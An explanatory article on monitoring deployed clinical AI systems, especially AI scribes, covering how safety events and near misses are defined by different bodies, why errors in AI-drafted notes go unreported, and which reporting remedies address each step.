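# Designing monitoring for a deployed clinical AI system: safety events, near misses and prospective output sampling

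## From an AI output to patient harm: which events there are to monitor

A clinical AI system is machine-learning software whose outputs feed into patient care. An output is one thing the system produces for one case, such as a draft note for a visit, a flag on a scan or a risk score for an inpatient. Hospitals and general practices now use these systems daily, and the systems make errors that testing before deployment did not show. Monitoring means looking for those errors while the system is in use and acting on them. The traditional tool is the incident report, a form that staff fill in when something has harmed or nearly harmed a patient, but most errors in AI outputs never lead to one. Finding the unreported errors takes a plan, and whoever writes it must first decide which events count, a question that official bodies answer differently.

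Clinical AI systems differ mainly in what they produce and who sees it first. Risk prediction systems use health record data to estimate a probability, for example that an inpatient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and raise an alert when it is high. Image-reading systems mark suspected findings on a scan or move urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list. Text-drafting systems include AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the visit note, and tools that draft replies to patients' messages. A few systems act without a clinician checking each case, such as software that renews repeat prescriptions or a symptom checker that advises people whether to seek care. The 2025 guidance *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and health-system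 group, also covers scheduling, billing codes and prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval of a treatment). Much of that software is administrative, but a late authorisation can delay treatment, as a missed finding can.

### How an error in an output reaches a patient

Suppose a patient tells her doctor she has cut her blood pressure tablet from 10 mg to 5 mg because it made her dizzy. The scribe software transcribes the recording, and a language model condenses the transcript into a draft note, which gives the dose as 10 mg. Unless the doctor notices and corrects the error before signing the note, 10 mg becomes the dose on record.

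According to *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), the contents of a signed note can be read by the next clinician, copied into later notes, condensed into a referral letter, and used in medication lists, billing codes, registries and other AI tools. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026), the editorial to which it replies, calls the scribe a "gateway technology" for this reason. In the invented case, a ward doctor who admits the patient three months later might prescribe 10 mg from the record. The patient might then faint and break a hip. Any of several people could have prevented the fall after the scribe drafted the note, but the clinician who treats the hip would have no reason to suspect the scribe.

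The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, tells makers of medical software to expect mostly this kind of indirect harm, which results from a decision that a clinician or patient took, or failed to take, because of what the software showed. MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* gives examples for each kind of tool: a triage system misses signs of stroke on a brain image, a tool meant to pick out normal X-rays labels an abnormal one as normal, or a risk calculator underestimates a patient's chance of heart disease and the patient goes untreated. The harm appears as a late diagnosis or a wrong treatment, which also happen without any software. Patients and families are often the first to notice that care has gone wrong, but they seldom know that an AI tool played a part (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, *AI Safety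 in Health Systems*, 2026).

AI-drafted notes can contain stranger errors than an outdated dose. In a Dutch-speaking heart clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the scribe turned the heart drug nebivolol into a sentence meaning that the patient reported no fun. Another draft advised continuing chemotherapy when the patient had only mentioned a past cancer. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They described drafts that attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient, or that included talk about another patient's chemotherapy, picked up when a nurse came into the room. A doctor who was at the visit can catch errors like these fairly easily, but a plausible wrong number is harder to spot.

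The number of people who can catch an error depends on the kind of system. A radiologist who reads every scan will see most findings that image-reading software missed, though perhaps hours late if the software put the scan low on the list. When software renews a prescription by itself, nobody in the clinic looks at the output, so only the pharmacist and the patient can notice a mistake.

### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

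The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026), guidance for departments that use AI to read scans, distinguishes evaluation, audit and monitoring. Evaluation means assessing a device before or at deployment to confirm that it performs as expected. A department that tests a detector for collapsed lungs on last year's X-rays is evaluating it. An audit is a periodic, structured comparison of outputs with a reference standard, such as a pathology result or an expert's reading. A radiologist could audit the detector by rereading a batch of films every six months and comparing the findings with the software's flags. Monitoring in the narrow sense is routine observation of indicators to notice change, and a weekly chart of the share of films flagged would count. The College also uses "post-deployment monitoring" for the whole programme, including audits.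 This broader meaning is sensible because a chart can show that the share of flagged films has changed, but not whether the flags have become less accurate.

Monitoring is still needed after a good evaluation, because the conditions of the test do not last. The software may change. One of the College's case studies describes an update to a tool that measures nodules on chest scans. An internal audit ran the old and new versions on the same scans, and they disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured size differed enough to alter the follow-up. The same can happen with scribes because, as Coiera and Fraile-Navarro note, a supplier may update or retrain the underlying language model. The equipment around the software may also change. At a breast screening site, a routine upgrade of the mammography system altered the contrast and processing of the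 images, and the AI tool's recall rate tripled to nearly half of all studies.

Patients and users also change, but more slowly. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after the development stage. The studies traced changes in performance to patients' ages, routes of admission, new laboratory assays, scanner makes and the COVID-19 period. One model performed markedly worse when its developers first ran it on live patients, with its outputs hidden from clinicians. Another system's performance held steady while its clinical surroundings changed. Users can cause problems even when the software stays the same, and one study recorded a probable case of automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine suggests. The review shows that performance can change after deployment, but it is a poor guide to how often this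 happens in an ordinary clinic that uses a scribe, because few of the studies followed a system in live use and many were in radiology.

### Errors, hazards and events

The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) defines an error as a failure to carry out a planned action as intended, or the use of a wrong plan. That definition suits people better than software, so here an error in an AI output means content that misstates, invents or leaves out something about the case, or a flag that is wrong about the image. Risk scores are harder to classify. If a patient given a 10% risk falls ill, the score may still have been sound, because one in ten such patients would be expected to fall ill. Only a series of cases can show that the probabilities are wrong.

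Many errors are not clinically significant. An error is clinically significant if, left uncorrected, it could make care worse. This depends on the harm the error could do, so it makes no difference whether somebody caught it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians used a similar test on 356 draft notes from a scribe pilot. They looked for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (content the software made up) and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if uncorrected.

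A safety event is any act, omission or output that harmed a patient or could have done so. Safety events range from a corrected draft to a death and fall into the following classes.

- A near miss is a safety event in which somebody caught the error, or chance stopped it, before it reached the patient.
- A no-harm event is an error that reached the patient or the record and did no detectable harm.
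- An adverse event is a safety event that harmed the patient. WHO adds that the harm must have been preventable, and uses "adverse reaction" for unavoidable harm from care that followed the correct process.

A hazard is a standing condition that makes errors likely, such as using a system on a patient group it was never tested on. A hazard can exist for months without causing an error.

In an example with invented numbers, a hospital's AI scribe drafts 10,000 visit notes a month, and 200 of the drafts (2%) contain a clinically significant error. Clinicians correct 160 of these (80%) before signing. The other 40 enter the record, so one signed note in 250 contains an error that could change a patient's care. The 160 are near misses, if a corrected draft qualifies as one, and their class does not change. The 40 are no-harm events on the day of signing, but any of them may become an adverse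 event later, when another clinician acts on the note.

Counting an error as having reached the patient once it is in the signed record is a choice, and a stricter definition would require somebody to act on it first. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* (Cooper, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes a receptionist who issued a prescription for one tablet twice a day instead of once a day, which the pharmacist, who knew the patient, corrected. The patient never took a wrong tablet, so under the stricter definition this was a near miss, but the error had left the clinic and was caught only because the pharmacist remembered the patient. The argument for using the signature as the cutoff is that signing ends the only planned check on the draft. Anyone who catches the error later does so by luck or extra diligence, usually without having heard the consultation.

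### One event under several official definitions

WHO classifies incidents by whether they reached the patient and whether they caused harm, using a blood transfusion as an example. If staff connect a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line but notice before the transfusion starts, that is a near miss. If the blood runs in and happens to be compatible, it is a no-harm incident, and if the patient dies of a reaction, it is a harmful incident. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, uses nearly the same words but defines reaching the patient more broadly. In its *Patient Safety Definitions*, an incident has reached the patient if a nurse hands them the wrong medicine, even if they recognise it and refuse it. WHO's example is still a near miss when the blood is already connected to the patient's line. IHI also uses "incident" only for events that reached someone, whereas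 WHO counts near misses as incidents. Incident counts from two hospitals may therefore not be comparable if the hospitals use different definitions.

The UK regulator has a single broad class, the adverse incident, which covers medical device events that "caused (or almost caused)" an injury, or that affected the treatment or diagnosis a person could receive. "Almost" applies only to injury in this definition, so an effect on diagnosis must actually have happened to count. The NHS's *Reporting safety issues about medical devices to the MHRA*, which advises organisations that adopt such devices, also includes events that almost caused a wrong or delayed diagnosis and treatment. A wrong dose that was corrected in a draft note easily fits the NHS version, but under the regulator's definition somebody would have to argue that it almost caused an injury. Both definitions include events that did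 no harm, whereas WHO calls an event adverse only if it caused harm.

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance describes events by what the software did. It says AI tools may contribute to "a near miss or harm", and its examples are unsafe recommendations, a major loss of performance after an update, and biased outputs. It asks organisations to handle these like patient safety events and record them in their internal incident systems. It defines neither near miss nor harm, and has no class for an error that reached the patient but caused no harm. The last two examples are patterns across many outputs, so they do not fit well into WHO's three types, each of which is based on a single patient.

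The table applies each wording to four events. The bodies have not ruled on these cases, and some entries are debatable.

| Event | WHO | UK regulator | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Definitions above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor corrects a wrong dose in a draft note | Near miss | Adverse incident only if an injury was close | Near miss | Near miss |
| A wrong dose stands in a signed note and nobody has acted on it | Near miss or no-harm incident, depending on whether the record counts | Doubtful: no injury, and no effect on treatment yet | Near miss, for want of a no-harm class | No-harm event |
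| A tool misses a bleed, the scan waits for hours, the patient recovers fully | No-harm incident | Adverse incident, because the diagnosis came late | Near miss, for want of a no-harm class | No-harm event |
| An update makes a tool less accurate and nobody has found an affected patient | Hazard | Safety concern that users can report | Treated like a patient safety event | Hazard |

The classifications differ most in the third row, where the same delayed scan is an adverse incident in Britain, a no-harm incident under WHO's scheme and a near miss under the American guidance. A hospital can use any of these vocabularies provided that it picks one, writes it down and does not compare its totals with those of a hospital that picked another.

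### Is a silently corrected draft a near miss?

Clinicians dispute the first row more than any other. They disagree about whether it is a near miss or ordinary editing when a doctor sees a wrong dose in a draft, corrects it and signs. In the illustrative hospital this happens 160 times a month. If these corrections count as near misses, the hospital has 200 safety events a month, four-fifths of them near misses. If they are ordinary editing, it has 40 safety events and no near misses.

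*MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*, an article in the GPs' magazine Pulse, covered the regulator's request that clinicians report even suspected inaccuracies in AI tools through its national scheme. The scheme's database then held no incident reports about AI scribes. In a comment under the article in August 2025, a British GP argued that an AI note is a first draft. Doctors don't report the slips they notice when rereading their own handwritten drafts, and the GP saw no reason to report the software's. The argument has some force, because everybody expects a draft to need work, and if the product is the signed note, a mistake corrected before signing was never part of the product.

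The number of corrections strengthens the objection. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey with 141 current users among British GPs, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of it. About half judged the errors insignificant or minor. Many edits don't correct errors at all. Of the 30 clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed, 17 described editing to correct inaccuracies, 25 to meet coding, legal or evidential standards, and 26 for professional style and brevity. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of stating that the patient does not have it. A count of edits would therefore mostly include changes made for style, billing or caution. Hospital staff reached the same conclusion about their own work long before AI scribes. In *Fix and forget or fix and report* (Hewitt and Chreim, 2015), a nurse said that reporting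 every wrong bag of fluid put back in time would mean drowning in paperwork.

As a precedent, American hospitals have for years used a measure that finds near misses in the log of the electronic record. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. If a clinician places an order for a patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within another ten minutes, the measure counts a wrong-patient error caught in time. The clinician corrects the error without filing a report, as a doctor does when correcting an AI draft. In 2018 one large health system logged about 21.4 million orders. Clinicians cancelled 385,965 of them within half an hour, and 11,537 of those fitted the wrong-patient pattern. The National Quality Forum, which endorses quality measures in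 the United States, accepted the measure in 2015. To check whether quick cancellations were errors, the researchers telephoned clinicians soon after the event. In an earlier study that they cite, 66% of medication orders cancelled within 45 minutes were errors.

A doctor's slip in a handwritten draft is informative only to that doctor, but an AI scribe that confuses two doses may make the same mistake in other consultations. The doctors in those consultations may be more tired or know the patient less well, and some will sign the note without noticing the error. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review of speech-recognition notes reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% but did not eliminate them. The errors that doctors catch are the best available evidence of which errors other doctors are missing.

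A corrected draft should count as a near miss if the error was clinically significant, such as a wrong dose. Other corrections, such as fixing a clumsy sentence, are just editing, and leaving them out removes most of the volume. Counting the rest need not add to doctors' paperwork, because the hospital can compare drafts with signed notes or have reviewers read a sample of both. The GP's argument is still a reason to read the near-miss count with care, since it means little without the count of errors that got through. If clinicians in the illustrative hospital grow used to good drafts and begin to catch 140 of the 200 errors instead of 160, near misses fall by an eighth, which looks like progress, but errors entering the record rise by half, from 40 to 60.

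### Omissions, ignored alerts and a child's scan

Omissions are hard to notice when rereading a draft note. Sorin and Klang give the example of a patient who mentions breathlessness, which the scribe leaves out. Nothing in the draft looks wrong, so the doctor can find the gap only by remembering the conversation. Once the doctor signs the note, the omission is a no-harm event by the definitions above, and it becomes an adverse event if the next clinician, unaware of the symptom, overlooks heart failure. It belongs to one of these classes even if nobody discovers it, but in practice it will not be counted until somebody compares the note with the recording. A hospital that learns of errors only from people who notice them will therefore conclude that its scribe adds things more often than it leaves them out, whether or not that is true.

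An ignored alert can be a safety event even when the AI's output is correct. Suppose a sepsis system flags a patient who does have sepsis, and no one responds for four hours. A review of the system's accuracy would count the alert as a success, but the definition of a safety event includes omissions, and the patient may have been harmed. Whether it is an event for the people who monitor the AI depends on why nobody responded. If the nurse had dismissed nine false alarms from the same system that night, the frequency of false alarms is a hazard and the system is part of the cause. If the alert appeared in a colour the nurse could not distinguish, the screen design is at fault; MHRA's examples of reportable incidents include a warning missed through a failure to allow for colour blindness. If the doctor was already treating the infection, nothing went wrong. The log shows one alert and no response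 in all three cases, so telling them apart requires asking the staff.

The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hypothetical case in which it is hard to find any software error. An emergency department uses an AI tool to move abnormal CT head scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. During a busy shift, a child with bleeding inside the skull is scanned. The tool is approved only for adults and does not prioritise the scan. The radiographer who takes the images sees the abnormality but tells nobody, assuming that the tool will flag it. The radiologist gets to the scan several hours later.

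The College calls this an adverse event. Under WHO's definition, it is one only if the delay harmed the child, and the case description does not include the child's outcome. Without harm, it would be a no-harm incident. It meets the UK regulator's definition either way because the diagnosis was late. The closest thing to an error was the radiographer's silence, which resulted from a false belief about what the tool covered. The underlying hazard had existed since the first day of use: adults and children shared one reading list, the tool was meant for adults, and staff did not know its limits.

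This hazard is realistic. The College cites a 2022 warning from the American College of Radiology about a real AI tool that failed to detect a bleed in a child's head, and a study that found that for 41% of radiology AI devices, it was unclear whether they were suitable for children. In the hypothetical case, the department keeps the tool for adults and changes its system so that every child's head scan goes to the top of the list, whether or not it is normal. If the tool produced no output for children's scans, reviewing its outputs could not have revealed the problem. Someone would have had to compare the scans the department took with those the tool was built to handle.

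## Why near misses go unreported

Doctors at the illustrative hospital correct 160 clinically significant errors a month in the scribe's drafts, and the safety team hears about almost none of them. Like many hospitals, the hospital relies on passive reporting, which means it learns of an error only when someone chooses to report it. That person first has to notice the error, see it as a safety event, connect it to the AI system and think it worth reporting. They also need the time and the means to file a report, and enough protection from blame to risk doing so. If any one of these conditions is missing, the error goes unreported.

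### From 200 errors to four reports

The hospital and the percentages in the table are invented. Each percentage is a share of the errors remaining after the row above.

| What has to happen | Illustrative share | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe makes a clinically significant error in a draft | | 200 |
| The doctor notices it | 80% | 160 |
| The doctor sees it as a safety event | 50% | 80 |
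| The doctor connects it to the AI scribe | 80% | 64 |
| The doctor thinks it worth reporting | 25% | 16 |
| The doctor has the time, means and safety to report it | 25% | 4 |

The product of the five shares is 0.02, so the safety team receives four reports for 200 errors. Each share is plausible. For instance, most doctors know that the scribe wrote the draft, but some will assume that they misspoke or that the old dose came from the medication list. Losses accumulate even when every step usually works. If each of the last four steps worked nine times in ten, the safety team would receive only 105 reports for the 160 near misses.

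Someone who reads the record later may still spot an error among the 40 that get past the doctor. Suppose later readers notice 10 of them and regard half of those as safety events, but connect only one in five of these to the scribe, since a signed note looks like the doctor's own work. With the last two shares unchanged, the 40 errors produce about 0.06 reports a month, or one every 16 months.

Nobody can report an error that goes unnoticed, and when a doctor does notice one, she fixes it in a few seconds while editing the note, after which there seems to be nothing left to report. The few reports the hospital does receive are almost all about errors that did no harm, and their number can fall as care gets worse. If doctors became less careful and caught 140 errors a month instead of 160, reports would drop from 4 to 3.5, a change too small to notice.

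### Noticing the error

The best measurements of how often staff notice and report errors come from medication errors on ordinary wards, with no AI involved. Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *What are incident reports telling us?* (2015), audited 3,291 patient records at two teaching hospitals in Sydney. They looked for prescribing errors, signs in the record that staff had detected them, and matching incident reports. They found 12,567 errors, of which 539 were clinically important, meaning likely to harm the patient. According to Macquarie University, where Westbrook led the work, staff reported seven of these 539 errors, although there was evidence that they had detected 118.

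Staff noticed about one important error in five, and reported about one in 17 of those they noticed. They may have noticed others without recording them, in which case they noticed more than these figures suggest and reported an even smaller share of what they noticed. The researchers also watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses of medicine. More than a quarter of the doses involved at least one error, and none of these led to an incident report. The hospital with more incident reports had the lower error rate at audit.

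A later study of the same design, *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024), found nearly the same proportions in children's hospitals. Of 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors, staff noticed 580 and reported 25. Of 40 prescribing errors that had harmed a child, they noticed seven and reported four. Among the errors they noticed, staff therefore reported more than half of the harmful ones but about one in 23 of the potentially serious ones. Seven cases are very few, but the gap is wide, and it fits the common complaint that people report injuries but not near misses.

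A simulation by Biro and colleagues gives reason to doubt that doctors reviewing AI drafts do better than ward staff, even though they are checking the text on purpose and were in the room. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the set-up, in which 20 primary care physicians were asked to answer 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained deliberate errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with the errors, and 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts were sent unedited. Three-quarters of the participants nevertheless rated the drafts as safe.

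Those physicians were answering messages and had no conversation to compare the draft against, so they may have missed more errors than a doctor editing her own visit note would. But the 80% assumed in the example may still be too high. If the doctors noticed only 35% of the errors, 130 of the 200 would enter the record each month, and the safety team would receive fewer than two reports.

Automation bias is one explanation, since somebody who has read fifty good drafts has little reason to read the next one closely. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the American health system MedStar, argues more generally in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) that people are not very good at tasks that require constant vigilance, so a physician who reads the AI's output is not always a safeguard.

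Omissions are even harder to notice, because nothing on the page prompts the reader to look. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which collects Pennsylvania's event reports, describes a similar problem that did not involve AI. A nurse realised that her pager was no longer receiving alarms from a patient's heart monitor. She sent test pages to the other nurses on her unit and found that none of their pagers worked. The failure affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had reported it because nobody there had noticed that the alarms had stopped. A safety team relying on reports alone would have concluded that only one unit had a problem.

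### Seeing it as a safety event

Many errors that staff notice go unreported because nobody thinks of them as events. Most of the evidence on this concerns harm, which hospitals track more closely than near misses. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice studied how much harm hospitals record. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025) describes the more recent study, in which reviewers read the medical records of 770 patients discharged from hospital in October 2018. All were on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. The reviewers identified 299 harm events. The office then asked the hospitals whether each event appeared in their incident reports or any other surveillance system, and received answers for 266.

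HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals had failed to capture 49% of 266 patient harm events. For another 16%, the office could not tell whether hospitals had captured them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Only 94 events, about 35%, had definitely entered a hospital's systems.

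The earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), put the share that hospitals missed at 86%. Some of the fall from 86% to 49% is probably real progress, but the 2012 figure covers only incident reporting systems, whereas the 2025 figure also counts events caught by other kinds of surveillance as captured. Fierce Healthcare reports that medical record reviews flagged 54% of the 94 captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. The share of harm that hospitals learn about from filed reports may have improved much less.

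The reasons staff gave were mostly about definitions. They had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. They described these as known complications, expected side effects or a normal part of care, according to Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026). Another 20% were hard to tell apart from the patient's underlying disease. For 18%, capturing such events was not standard practice at the hospital (Lean Blog gives 16%). In the earlier study, administrators similarly told the inspectors that staff had not perceived 61% of all harm events as reportable, and had failed to report another 25% that were of a kind they usually report. Roughly seven in ten of the missed events in that study therefore went unreported because staff did not think they were reportable, and the rest because of lapses.

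Neither study counted near misses, so anything they imply about corrected AI drafts is an inference. A nurse who doesn't report a real injury because it seems a normal part of care is unlikely to report a wrong dose that somebody deleted before it reached the patient. The results from the children's hospitals also support this inference. There are two reasons for caution. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm, so the chance of capture does not simply rise with severity. More than half of the harm events among these patients were also not preventable, and many could reasonably be described as known complications, which a dose invented by an AI scribe could not.

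Users of AI also excuse not reporting errors by saying that the output was only a draft. A British GP who argued this in Pulse had noticed the errors and knew their source, but did not regard them as safety events. A better reporting form will not get a doctor who takes that view to file a report.

### Connecting it to the AI

A doctor who corrects an AI scribe's draft usually knows that AI wrote it, but with most other clinical AI systems, the people who see the consequences may not know that AI was involved. If software moves a scan down the list, the radiologist sees only that the scan arrived late. If a risk score inside the health record is too low, ward staff see only a patient who deteriorated without warning. Joyce and colleagues say that hospitals miss such events or attribute them to something else partly because some staff are less aware of AI tools than others, and because frequent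 software updates may alter the risks. The number of tools makes this worse. Duke Health, an academic health system in North Carolina, manages more than 100 algorithms, which is more than any clinician can be expected to know.

Even safety specialists are often unsure whether they have seen an AI error. The American patient safety non-profit ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, who would normally read reports of such errors. When asked whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed to be incorrect or misleading, 31% said they had, 34% said they had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These percentages are rough because the survey was small and ECRI published it to announce a new channel for reporting AI problems.

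Event reports often leave out the AI. Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, searched Pennsylvania's state-wide collection of event reports and found very few that described AI as a cause. Taylor thinks the true number could be higher. Some reporters don't know that the software they use is AI-enabled, and others know but write neither "AI" nor the product's name, so a search doesn't find their reports. A clinician may also follow a poor recommendation whose effects appear only much later. In one reported case, a new AI program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were slow to find an urgent one, a delay that a nurse could easily have reported as a staffing problem.

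Once a doctor signs a note drafted by an AI scribe, any wrong dose the software introduced is recorded as that doctor's statement. A ward doctor who discovers it three months later will assume that her colleague mistyped or misheard. If she reports it at all, she will report a documentation error by a clinician. The hospital might then remind the clinician to take more care, and the scribe would go on making the same mistake for everybody else.

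### Deciding whether to report

Some people notice an error, recognise it as an event, know that the AI caused it, and still do not report it. Lean Blog cites research by Ethan Burris of the University of Texas that separates two reasons employees stay silent: fear of punishment or blame, and futility, the belief that speaking up is safe but changes nothing.

The belief that reporting is futile has some basis in fact. HHS OIG had enough information to trace what followed 48 of the harm events that hospitals captured. Hospitals investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring. If fewer than one in four recorded injuries leads to a change, a doctor can reasonably expect less from reporting a sentence she has already corrected. Lean Blog concludes from the findings that futility deters staff from reporting much more than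 fear does. That may be right, but the inspectors got their answers from hospitals, which are unlikely to tell a federal inspector that their nurses are afraid to report.

Futility probably suppresses reports of near misses, while fear suppresses reports of the more dangerous errors in signed notes. A doctor who corrects a draft has done her job well, so she has little to fear from reporting the error, but she also has little to gain. A doctor who discovers that she signed a note with the wrong dose last month has a good reason to report it, because the patient may be taking the wrong tablets, but she would have to admit that she approved the note. At a public discussion that Healthcare Innovation covered, Ratwani said that contracts typically shield suppliers of electronic health records from liability, leaving clinicians and health systems liable, and that AI seems to be going the same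 way. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider liability protections for this reason.

Lack of time also matters, though less than people often suppose. If an incident form takes five minutes (another invented figure), reporting all 160 near misses at the illustrative hospital would take about 13 hours a month, spread over every doctor who uses the scribe. If doctors edited half of the 10,000 drafts and reported every edit, it would take more than 400 hours. Lack of time is therefore a good reason not to report every edit, but a weak reason not to report wrong doses. A doctor in a busy clinic still has to decide whether the edit she has just made needs reporting, and it is always easiest to sign the note and call the next patient.

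### A feedback box in the scribe app

The health system at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has, in effect, tested what happens when reporting is easy. Its physicians can type free-text comments about the note for a specific visit into the app of their AI scribe, Abridge. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied these comments. Physicians did not have to find an incident form or work out whether AI was involved, since every comment was about the scribe's note.

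Between June 2024 and October 2025, the scribe handled 50,123 visits for 470 physicians, who commented on 467 of the visits (0.93%). Of the 470 physicians, 415 never commented, while a single user wrote 151 comments, nearly a third. After removing 77 comments unrelated to safety, the researchers sorted the rest by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication problems such as misspelled names, wrong doses and unclear tapering instructions. The next largest, with 67, concerned sleep medicine and seems to reflect one sleep specialist who wrote many comments. Dai and colleagues note that this count doesn't show that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine.

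Nobody checked the 50,123 notes for errors, so the 0.93% is neither an error rate nor, strictly, the share of errors that were reported. It is hard to believe that the other 99% of drafts were all fine, given that many of the British GPs surveyed found errors in at least a tenth of their scribes' documentation, and that Ratwani's team finds several errors per visit when it evaluates scribes. Those findings come from other products under other conditions, and many of the errors are trivial, but the rates are far higher than 0.93%. Dai and colleagues offer the obvious explanation that physicians may correct an error without reporting it.

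Physicians gave more feedback when UCSF asked for it. In a survey of its scribe users, 279 physicians answered the open questions, five times as many as ever used the box. Most of these respondents used products other than Abridge, so the two groups are not directly comparable. Some praised the scribe's accuracy, but others described invented diagnoses and examination findings, wrong immunisation records and missing symptoms.

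However, physicians can evidently notice an omission when the missing part matters to them. Fifty-nine of the comments concerned conversations that the scribe had left out or cut short, such as a discussion of the risks of surgery. Surgeons have strong reasons to want that consent discussion in the note, but physicians have less reason to look for a passing remark about breathlessness.

### What each remedy can repair

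Hospitals that want more reports have several remedies to choose from, and each works on a different part of the chain.

Duke Health has chosen to add an AI flag to its existing safety report form. The reporter marks that an AI tool may have been involved, and a reviewer who understands AI joins the usual review. The flag makes it easier to connect an event to the AI and lets the safety team find such reports without searching the text for product names. However, it only works for someone who is already filling in the form and already suspects the software. At the illustrative hospital, a perfect flag would raise the share of doctors who connect the error to the scribe from 80% to 100%, and the number of reports from four to five. MedStar has a similar option, which Ratwani calls "a weak solution" because users may attribute a problem to something completely different.

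The flag would be more useful for tools that users cannot see, but in those cases the reporter often doesn't know enough to tick the box. The hospital's safety team could instead look up which tools had a part in the patient's care, using the searchable inventory of all AI tools in use that Joyce and colleagues recommend. A ticked box also records little. *From model failure to system harm* proposes that a report should state the product and version, the output, what the user did in response and, where possible, how many cases the tool handled, so that somebody can work out a rate. Few doctors will type all this in, but the software could attach much of it automatically.

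One-click feedback, such as a thumbs-down button next to the draft, saves time and makes clear which system the complaint concerns. The doctor also doesn't have to decide whether an error is serious enough to count as a safety event. Duke's inbox for AI concerns that are not safety events has a similar purpose. If a button at the illustrative hospital made reporting effortless and always identified the scribe as the source, but changed nothing else, the number of reports would rise from four to 20. UCSF's experience suggests that even this may be optimistic, although typing a comment is more work than pressing a button. However, a click provides very little information. A doctor might press the button because of a wrong dose or an ugly sentence, and somebody has to open the draft to find out which. If a few enthusiasts do most of the clicking, as at UCSF, the totals will mainly reflect what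 annoys them.

Emerson Health, a health system in Massachusetts, tried to reduce fear and futility instead. It spent several years building a "just culture", in which managers weigh an individual's responsibility against faults in the system and do not punish people for honest mistakes. According to TechTarget's *How a Mass. health system boosted patient safety reporting by 500%*, reports rose by 500%, to six times the earlier number, and "near-miss reporting" went from 18% to 58%. TechTarget does not define that percentage. If it is the share of all reports that describe near misses, then near-miss reports grew about nineteenfold, while reports of other events roughly tripled. This would mean that near-miss reporting responds best to a change in culture, presumably because so many near misses had gone unreported before.

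The Emerson figures come from the system's own vice president for quality, and there was no comparison hospital. Emerson also changed more than its culture. Staff had complained that reports went into a black hole, and its software now lets the people involved in an event follow the review and see how it ended. The rise might therefore be due to less fear, visible results or both, and the article gives no way to separate them. The article also covers safety reports of every kind, not AI specifically. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List* relays ECRI's sensible advice to apply the same approach to AI and encourage staff to speak up about it, but there is no comparable result for an AI system yet. If the illustrative hospital matched Emerson's sixfold rise, it would receive 24 reports a month about 160 near misses.

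Telling staff what came of their reports directly addresses the belief that reporting is futile. ECRI promises to investigate each submission to its own reporting network and share the findings with the person who sent it. A hospital will find that promise harder to keep for an AI scribe than for a broken infusion pump, because only the supplier can change the model, and the supplier may say nothing for months. Telling a doctor that the supplier has the report but has not yet acted is better than silence, but it will not persuade the doctor to write many more. If good feedback doubled the share of doctors at the illustrative hospital who think a report worthwhile, from 25% to 50%, the number of reports would rise from four to eight.

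A hospital or regulator might also make reporting compulsory, but compulsory reporting of harm has worked poorly in the United States. Of the 94 harm events that hospitals had captured, 15 fell under federal or state reporting rules, and hospitals reported five of them. Maxwell attributes the shortfall partly to confusion about which events met the criteria. Staff at one hospital, for example, believed that a patient had arrived with a gut infection, but it had developed more than three days after admission. A rule requiring doctors to report AI errors would cause the same confusion unless it specified which corrections to report.

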